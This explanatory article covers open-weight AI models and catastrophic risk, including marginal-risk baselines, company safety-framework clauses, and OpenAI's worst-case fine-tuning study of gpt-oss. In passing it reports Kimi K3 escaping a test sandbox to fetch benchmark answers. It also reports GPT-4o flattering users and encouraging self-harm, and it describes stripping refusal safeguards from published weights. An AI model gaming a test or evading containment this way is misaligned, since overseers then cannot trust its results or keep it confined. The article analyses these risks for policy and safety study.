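# What new open-weight AI models make possible, and how that bears on catastrophic risk

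## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid connection for programmers (an API). ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Someone using a chat window may be unable to tell which kind of model produces the answers. The difference is who holds the parameters, which determines what the developer can still do about the model a month or a year after release.

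The file holds the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets slightly better at predicting text. Everything the model learns to do, from French grammar to programming, is stored in the finished weights. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At only half a byte per weight, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes. An external hard drive can hold that, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server full of specialized processors.

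Whether people can run an open-weight model on their own hardware depends on its size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, fits on one good graphics card when compressed. To use the largest models, most people rent time from a company that hosts a copy. This can also help the developer. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies provide that capacity.

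People often call these models "open source", a software term for code that anyone may read, change and reuse. The analogy is loose, because a programmer can read source code and work out what it does but can learn almost nothing from reading a list of 2.8 trillion numbers, and developers often keep the training data to themselves. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, reserves "fully open" for models under a recognized open-source license such as Apache or MIT. That test covers only legal terms, so a model can pass it while its training data stays secret. Understanding AI, a newsletter, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who says many companies will not use Chinese open models, partly for fear that someone has compromised their output. Lambert thinks the models are probably safe, but with current techniques nobody can rule out tampering without seeing the training data.

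### Fine-tuning, agent tools and benchmarks

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to make it better at some task or to change how it behaves. The national program AI Singapore used it to adapt Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. Developers do something similar on a far larger scale before they release a product. Moonshot AI built its newest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving Kimi K3 substantially more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. Both the developer and anyone who downloads the weights can therefore keep changing a model's behavior after its release.

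A language model by itself only produces text. An agent tool is ordinary software that carries out the commands in that text and feeds each result back to the model. With such a tool, a model can edit files, run programs and search the web for minutes or hours without a person stepping in. Amazon (2026) reports that its open-weight model Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on an internal software-engineering test. The tool is separate from the weights, so a user can attach a better one to an old model at any time.

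Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often the share of tasks a model solves at the first attempt. Scores that developers publish for their own models invite suspicion, but they sometimes hold up well when others run the test. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Amazon, a competitor, got 63.3% when it ran the test itself. The choice of benchmark matters much more than who runs it. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, by 77.9 to 71.3 on a software test called DeepSWE, but loses by 35.7 to 61.2 on a test of scientific work at the command line. Someone who saw only one of these results could conclude that open models had caught up, or that they were far behind.

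### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out that November, after OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI kept its next large models closed, and Meta took the lead in open release with its Llama family, which began in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter, calls Llama-2-70B the first open model to approach the frontier, meaning the strongest models of the time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which rivaled OpenAI's o1 reasoning model at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI returned to open release that August with gpt-oss, but by then Chinese developers led in open models. Moonshot's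 Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, released eight months later, had nearly three times as many. Xinhua reported that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in overall intelligence, behind two closed American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn, while Moonshot was under pressure from Washington, where the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips.

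As of early December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on most public tests. Its weights were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In Amazon's comparison, it has the best open score on eight of nine public benchmarks. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, leads on the ninth and on all three tests that Amazon built itself, though those three results should be treated with some caution. GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Mistral Large 4 from France and Inkling 2 Small from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab are close behind. The best closed models remain ahead by roughly four to seven months, according to the 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

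Two newer models do not belong on the list yet. MiniMax M4 ties Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, but Artificial Analysis still classes it as closed, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). MiniMax plans to publish the weights within weeks, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). Z.ai had also not yet released the weights of GLM-5.4 on November 23, when Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quoted the company's promise to do so after "necessary safety hardening".

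### The controls a developer gives up

Suppose a developer learns, weeks after launch, that people are using its closed model to write fraudulent letters. It can search usage records to find out who is doing this and how often, then close their accounts. It can add a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers. If the problem is in the model itself, the developer can train a corrected version and switch every user to it at once, or take the model offline.

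These safeguards work because every request passes through a service the developer controls. Requests to a copy run elsewhere don't. The developer can't monitor that copy or ban its users, since it has no traffic to watch and no account to close. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say filters are well worth publishing alongside the weights, but a user who holds the model can switch them off. The developer can post a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Taking down the download page doesn't remove copies people already have. Someone who holds the weights can also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

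The developer keeps all of these powers over its own service. Moonshot, for example, still sells access to Kimi through its apps and API, and can ban customers there. Companies that host copies can also monitor their own customers under their own rules. These controls probably catch a fair amount of careless misuse, but they do little to stop someone who wants to avoid attention and can run the model on a private server.

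Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how publishing weights removes a developer's ability to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model can become much harder to get once its developer stops offering it. Most ordinary users would presumably move to a newer model anyway. Release is irreversible in the sense that developers cannot reach the copies people have chosen to keep.

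Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also loses sight of how people use and modify the model. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, over 170,000 of them built on Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Many open models are modified several times in several countries, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to say who is accountable when one of them does harm. Download figures are a poor substitute for usage records. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. That is more than the number of people alive, so it must include many repeat downloads, and it doesn't show how many people use the models.

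Because publishing a model's weights can't be undone, the time just before publication matters more than it would for a closed model. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on July 17 and published the weights on July 27; for K3.1 Pro the interval was about twelve days. During this interval the developer has every control described above and can watch for uses it did not foresee, which is why Casper and colleagues argue for staged release. The developer can also change the training itself, as Moonshot says it did when it removed material related to cyberattacks. Still, ten or twelve days is a short time to discover a rare kind of misuse, and a company may have commercial reasons for selling access first.

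### What people gain

The UK government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the dangers of open weights and also their benefits, beginning with private hosting. An organization that runs its own copy of a model sends no data to the developer, which can determine whether a hospital or bank uses AI at all. Amazon says its customers asked for open weights so they could run models on their own hardware or customize them with their own data.

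Of the benefits, adaptation has the most visible results. The Chinese display manufacturer BOE combined open models with data from its production lines to build a system that now helps its factories find and repair defects. Such a company gets a capable base model without paying to train one, and the model is often cheap to use. According to 凤凰网科技, Hugging Face's autumn survey compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), with Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, at $50. GLM-5.2 also did better on one test of web-page design, but that test is narrow, and the survey claims a tenfold saving only for some uses.

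Stability is an underappreciated benefit of open weights. A downloaded model stays the same, while the provider of a closed model can change or retire it, forcing anyone who built a product on it to adapt. Because publication is irreversible, OpenAI cannot take gpt-oss away from a small firm that depends on it, just as it cannot recall the model from a criminal. Scientists can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

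Publishing a model's weights also helps outsiders do safety research. Through an API, a researcher sees mostly questions and answers. With the weights, the researcher can record what happens inside the model, alter parts of it and observe the effect. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and AISI says some of its own work on model transparency needs access to weights. Without open models, much of this work would depend on closed developers' permission. Casper and colleagues also count the decentralization of power among the benefits. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, argues more bluntly that closed development leaves AI to a few companies and nations. The Chinese state has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the concern is serious.

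### Two sizes of disaster and two ways to get there

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be catastrophic, but the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might kill far fewer people and still count as existential. A finding that a model would help an attacker kill many people is therefore evidence of catastrophic risk, but showing that the risk is existential also requires an argument that humanity would not recover.

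Either kind of disaster could come about through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the model helps. Publishing the weights directly affects this risk because monitoring, filters and bans are all aimed at users. Loss of control means an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and people cannot correct or stop it. Constantin recounts a very mild example of the unwanted behavior, in which Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to find a benchmark's answers online. Nobody lost control of anything important. But K3's weights were already public by August, when the episode drew scrutiny, so Moonshot could not have withdrawn the model if the behavior had been worse.

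Misuse could also lead to loss of control, for example if someone deliberately set a capable model to work with no supervision and no way to stop it. The developer of a closed model can cut off access to the copies on its own service, but someone would have to find the machine running an open model before they could stop it.

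## Marginal capability and marginal risk: compared with what?

Little of what a new open model can do is entirely new. People could write malicious software and forge photographs before language models existed, and each model's abilities overlap heavily with those of the one before it. People therefore usually judge a release by what it adds. Marginal capability is what a new model lets a user do beyond what a stated baseline already allowed. Marginal risk is the expected harm a release adds over a stated baseline. Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes.

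Marginal capability and marginal risk are defined only relative to a specified baseline, the tools people would have without the release. Suppose half of a group of novices can complete some harmful task with the help of a new open model.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed with the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10% | 40 points |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards working | 15% | 35 points |
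| Best open model of a year ago | 30% | 20 points |
| Best open model of today | 45% | 5 points |

All four figures in the last column correctly describe the same model. A developer who wanted the release to look harmless would cite the bottom row, and a critic would cite the top one. The closed model may be the most capable, but it refuses most requests of this kind, so it helps novices little more than web search does.

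A new model may add capability but hardly any risk, because defenders have already blocked the attacks it would help with or because nobody with bad intentions needed the help. A release can also add risk without adding capability, because an open model that only matches a closed one still lets people do in private what the closed model's developer might have noticed and stopped.

Developers like to assess marginal risk partly because total risk is hard to measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, but that a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists heightened marginal risk over existing tools among the features that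 make a danger worth covering in a company's safety policy. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries instead decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and judge a system against that standard within a stable baseline.

### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known version of the marginal risk idea in the debate about open models. Its 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, several of which publish or host open models. The paper sets out six steps for assessing a form of misuse. Spear phishing, which uses fraudulent emails tailored to one victim, is a convenient example.

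1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service would use a model differently.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Criminals were sending such emails long before anyone could download a language model.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
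4. Give evidence of what open models add, taking those defenses into account. A filter may stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk to society. A study that never measured the baseline also can't show that the added risk is small.

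They also worked through two cases, with opposite results. In one, the automated search for security flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix them first. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same thing. They were judging the models of early 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. Applying their judgment to Kimi K3.1 Pro would require checking those assumptions again.

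The other case was sexual imagery of real people, altered without their consent. Before open models, people had used Photoshop for this for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images using older techniques. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the fine-tuned model, people with no skill could use it on a laptop or even a phone. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, with documented victims and no easy defense. Open models added to the risk by making an old abuse quick and easy, so a model can matter even if it does nothing people couldn't do before.

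The framework has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It does not weigh added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it, so it cannot be used on its own to decide whether to release one. It covers only risks that someone has already identified. A footnote also excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over, which are much of what people mean by existential risk.

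### The comparisons the US government used

In July 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. It defines marginal risks as those that open weights introduce beyond the risks from closed models or from other technologies. To count, a risk must pass three tests:

- It must be greater for powerful open models than for powerful closed ones.
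- It must be greater than the risk from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from lesser AI models, for instance those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It must come from models whose developers have yet to publish the weights, over and above what open models already in circulation make possible.

These comparisons suit the NTIA's task of advising on policies aimed specifically at open models. If closed models are equally dangerous, restricting only open ones makes little sense. Since nobody can recall published weights, a restriction works best on models not yet published.

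The tests work much less well for other questions. If open and closed models gave terrorists the same help, and that help made attacks ten times as likely, the marginal risk of open models in the NTIA's sense would be zero because closed models would pose the same risk, even though the world would be far more dangerous. The agency warned that its approach did not mean it was wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist, and it wanted governments to manage the risks of both open and closed models.

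The NTIA also admitted that its tests were hard to apply. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results help establish a baseline but reveal little about what the next release will add. The agency expected that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release, and it recommended a monitoring program instead of immediate limits.

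### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The most important choice in setting a baseline is whether to include other AI models that already exist. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, defines a pre-AI baseline as one that leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of company safety policies found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

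*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses a post-AI baseline, comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss models with existing open and closed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. It defines one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by what a model would let a team do that the team otherwise could not, and suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The policy also provides for decisions based on how Anthropic's risks compare with those from other developers' current systems.

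A post-AI baseline changes with every release, unlike a pre-AI baseline, because people compare each new model with those already available. The choice of baseline can therefore make a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose five open models appear one after another, and each raises some risk by 30% over the models already available. Each adds only 30% when compared with its predecessors, but together they raise the risk to about 3.7 times its level before the first release.

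| Release | Increase over the models already available | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.30 times |
| 2 | 30% | 1.69 times |
| 3 | 30% | 2.20 times |
| 4 | 30% | 2.86 times |
| 5 | 30% | 3.71 times |

Each release looks modest, but five releases that each raise risk by 30% multiply the starting risk by about 3.7. If the chance of some disaster was one in 1,000 a year, it is now about one in 270. A rule that demanded extra safeguards whenever risk doubled would take effect at the third release if risk were measured against a pre-AI baseline, but would never take effect under a post-AI baseline. Smaller steps make this problem worse, because ten releases that each add 14% produce almost the same total while each looks about half as worrying. Five releases can happen quickly. Moonshot AI alone published three very large models in the twelve months to November 2026.

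The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, which is too pessimistic if defenders improve their defenses between releases. If better defenses cut the risk by a fifth after each release, the same five models raise it by only about 22% in total. Comparing two models can't show whether defenses improve that quickly, which has to be measured separately for each threat.

Open-weight developers have begun to acknowledge the problem. In November 2026, Z.ai and the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It warns that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable, and it calls for developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The ICML paper goes somewhat further, recommending that developers say which baseline they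 use, disclose more about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### When a competitor's model is the baseline

Some companies have written a post-AI baseline into their own rules. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a company will apply as its models become more dangerous. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model with less protection.

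OpenAI's version had the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, the company said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI 2026).

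Meta's framework treated a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies published equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would meet this definition, because the other would still make the catastrophe possible. In a looser clause, Microsoft said only that its assessment also considers what a model adds over available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes this clause for making Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

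The case for such clauses is fairly intuitive. Safeguards take money and time, and they annoy legitimate customers. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a company that keeps its safeguards accepts these drawbacks without making anyone much safer, and it may lose business to a less careful firm. Williams and colleagues grant that this reasoning looks sensible but doubt that companies can show it applies.

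To use a marginal-risk clause honestly, a company has to establish that the rival model is as capable as it seems, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave total risk about the same. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company can learn less about a rival's model from public documents, and some safeguards don't show in a model's behavior. The company also stands to profit from concluding that it can lower its safeguards.

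Even a correct assessment of the rival doesn't guarantee that total risk stays level. For misuse risk to stay level, attackers would have to know that the less protected model exists and be able to switch to it easily, and using both models together would have to give them no extra help. Switching from a closed model to an open one can be hard, since somebody has to find the hardware and set it up. Williams and colleagues also think it unlikely that combining models would give no extra help, because models have different strengths. For accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, the reasoning fails almost completely, since the harm grows with the number of people exposed. It fails at least as badly for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with its own independent 1% chance nearly doubles the risk.

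Williams and colleagues also describe two ways such clauses could weaken safety standards. One careless company could lead the others to quickly lower their safeguards to match. Or many companies could each accept a small increase in risk until the total became large, though no one had chosen it, as in the calculation with five releases. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline telling a regulator that it should be allowed to do less about safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

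A closed developer that wants to invoke these clauses by citing a less protected rival will find the best evidence among open-weight models, because anyone can test one and confirm that its safeguards can be removed. An open release could therefore increase risk by giving closed developers a reason to relax their own safeguards, an effect that comparing capabilities would miss.

Anthropic dropped its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised strong safeguards but could lower them if competitors fell short. It now promises less at the outset and will adopt the stronger measures if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see some merit in it. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the old promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an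 incentive to claim that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

### "The capability is already available"

People who defend a particular release often argue that the capability is already available, so the release adds little. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. An existing model or tool can already do the harmful task about as well as the new model.
2. The people who would misuse the new model can get the existing one and use it for that task.
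3. Having the new model as well gives them little further help.
4. The existing one will stay available whatever this developer decides.
5. The release will not change what other developers do.

All five can be true. If a small company published a slightly worse imitation of Kimi K3.1 Pro next month, it would add almost nothing to what an attacker could already download. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for models that only replicate capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines, so developers often assert the equivalence without measuring it. A similar overall score isn't enough to establish it, because a model can beat a rival on one test and lose to it on another, as Amazon's comparison showed, and a particular attack might depend on either skill.

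Comparisons with closed models tend to go wrong on the premise about access. A closed model can be excellent at a harmful task and still be useless to an attacker if its safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe without examining those safeguards, because users do get around them. The comparison should be of how much help an attacker can actually get from each model, given refusals and account bans.

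A new open model can also help by making a task cheaper or more convenient, or by letting more people do it, as happened with sexual imagery. And the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or strengthen its filters. The argument that a new open model adds little risk because similar models already exist is therefore strongest when people have already downloaded an equally capable open model, and much weaker when the existing model is closed.

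That makes one recommendation from Tse and colleagues questionable. They would base the amount of testing and monitoring on how a release compares with the closed frontier, with the most for open models that exceed it, standardized tests for those that equal it, and lighter measures for those well below it. But open models nearly always trail the best closed ones, so if "well below" came to mean a few months behind, the most dangerous model that anyone can run without supervision could qualify for the lighter measures. Tse and colleagues also recommend testing what a determined person could turn a model into, which would reduce the problem if developers did it for every strong release.

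The premise about other developers gets the least attention. A release can set an example, push rivals to publish their own weights sooner, or trigger another developer's competitor clause. These effects are hard to estimate, and most assessments leave them out, which in effect treats them as zero.

### Krueger's objections and the best reply

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2026 that a release is not acceptable merely because it adds little risk. If a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of another equally careless laboratory would not excuse it. Krueger grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair defense, but thinks few people would accept it from someone who puts everybody's life at risk.

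The example doesn't quite support its point. Two careless laboratories are almost twice as likely to start a pandemic as one, so the marginal risk of each is large, and anyone who analyzed it honestly would condemn both. But when two open models give a terrorist identical help, the second adds nothing to the first. Biologists do sometimes consider marginal risk. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more relatively low. However, biologists do so under strict regulation, which AI developers mostly lack.

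Krueger's objection about cooperation is more serious. If every developer takes the others' behavior as given, each can correctly conclude that stopping alone would achieve little, so all of them carry on, even though they might have done much better by agreeing to stop together. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable for one company acting alone, but may be quite avoidable for all the companies acting together, or for a government.

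He also objects on practical grounds that a company can keep its marginal risk low by moving toward danger at the same speed in smaller steps, and that ten companies that each add a little risk in a month add a lot together. With only three to ten leading developers, he reasons, each one's share would be between a tenth and a third of the total risk, and if the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, a share that large is unacceptable too.

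Krueger concedes that this estimate of each developer's share is too simple, because one disaster may be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that any one of them could cause alone. The total risk is 87.5%. Removing any one developer would lower it to 75%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 12.5 points. Those contributions add up to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points of the total risk not attributed to any developer. Williams and colleagues give the example of asbestos, where courts have faced a similar problem. A worker may have inhaled so much asbestos at several mines that precautions at any single mine would not have prevented the disease. Some courts hold each mine liable anyway.

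The best reply to Krueger is that a decision-maker controls only the difference its own choice makes. If attackers would be just as well equipped without a model, withholding it may keep the developer from being complicit, but it protects nobody and denies the hospital the private copy it wanted. Anthropic makes a related argument about whole companies. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The collective-action problem is real, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

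The reply is correct but incomplete, and applying it fully requires more than developers usually do. The difference a choice makes includes its effect on competitors, on public expectations and on the chance of an agreement. A developer that counts only what its model adds on a test leaves these effects out. Anthropic's policy is meant to account for some of them. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is relatively small. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report justifying that decision.

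Marginal risk also depends on who is deciding. The developer of the fifth model in the invented series controls a 30% increase in risk. A government that can set rules before the first model appears controls all five releases, and so the whole rise to 3.7 times the starting risk.

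## The most a released model can be made to do

Comparing a new open-weight model with any baseline requires first measuring what the model can do, which can be done in two ways. One is to test the model as released, with its training to refuse harmful requests intact. The other is to estimate its capability ceiling, the most that people can make it do with determined modification and good tools. The results can differ greatly. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, and the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers modified it, the model beat their approximate baseline for human experts, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

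Part of that gap comes from the model's refusals and part from the limits of its abilities. Removing the refusals exposes abilities the model already had, while further training and better tools can add new ones. Refusal tests measure only how often the unmodified model refuses, and they don't always measure that well. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine open and closed models on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. All nine score between 98% and 99.8%, including GLM-5.2 at 98.5%. Yet GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

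Even a perfect refusal score would reveal little about what a model can be made to do if anyone can retrain it. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming its general abilities, and Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. Refusals do deter users who lack the skill or patience to modify a model themselves, but Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Government tests of unmodified open models are useful, but they underestimate what those models can be made to do.

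The most a released model can be made to do depends on how much money and skill go into modifying it. Someone with unlimited money and skill could retrain almost any model into a far better one, but they would not need the released model to do so. The important question is how much the release helps people who could not have built the model themselves.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers asked how capable gpt-oss could become in biology and cybersecurity, and whether that would exceed what people could already get from other models. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then played that role themselves, using the company's best in-house methods. Before this, developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful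 requests. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the usual way to deal with malicious fine-tuning had been to ignore it.

The researchers compared the modified model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

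| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in written protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
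| Outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The modified model remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI says gpt-oss fell short of o3, but the two performed about equally in SecureBio's tests, so the margin can't have been large.

In cybersecurity, the modification helped very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model had to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Repeated attempts could make up for some of these failures, but the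 researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be feasible for someone searching code offline, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High. The researchers thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

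### How well the conclusion holds up

OpenAI modified its own model but not the open rivals, and it did not give them the same tools, because it lacked the capacity to do this for every model. This imbalance strengthens the conclusion, because competent modification would have raised the rivals' scores or left them unchanged, so gpt-oss's lead would not have grown. On these tests, the comparison therefore gives an upper limit on what gpt-oss added, provided that OpenAI got its own model close to the best scores it could reach.

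That proviso is harder to establish, because an attempt to raise a model's capability can show the least the model can be made to do, but not the most. OpenAI's methods were among the best anywhere, but its researchers list reasons they may have fallen short, including small training sets and fairly simple tools. They also compared models only by test scores, although a model that is easier to run or modify might do more harm at the same score. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, but the evidence supports a claim about test scores much better than one about harm.

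METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. Several of the 17 concerned the test of finding errors in protocols. The label "High" might depend on this test, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests. An early version of the test had overestimated performance. METR also asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it published neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't check how close the modified model came.

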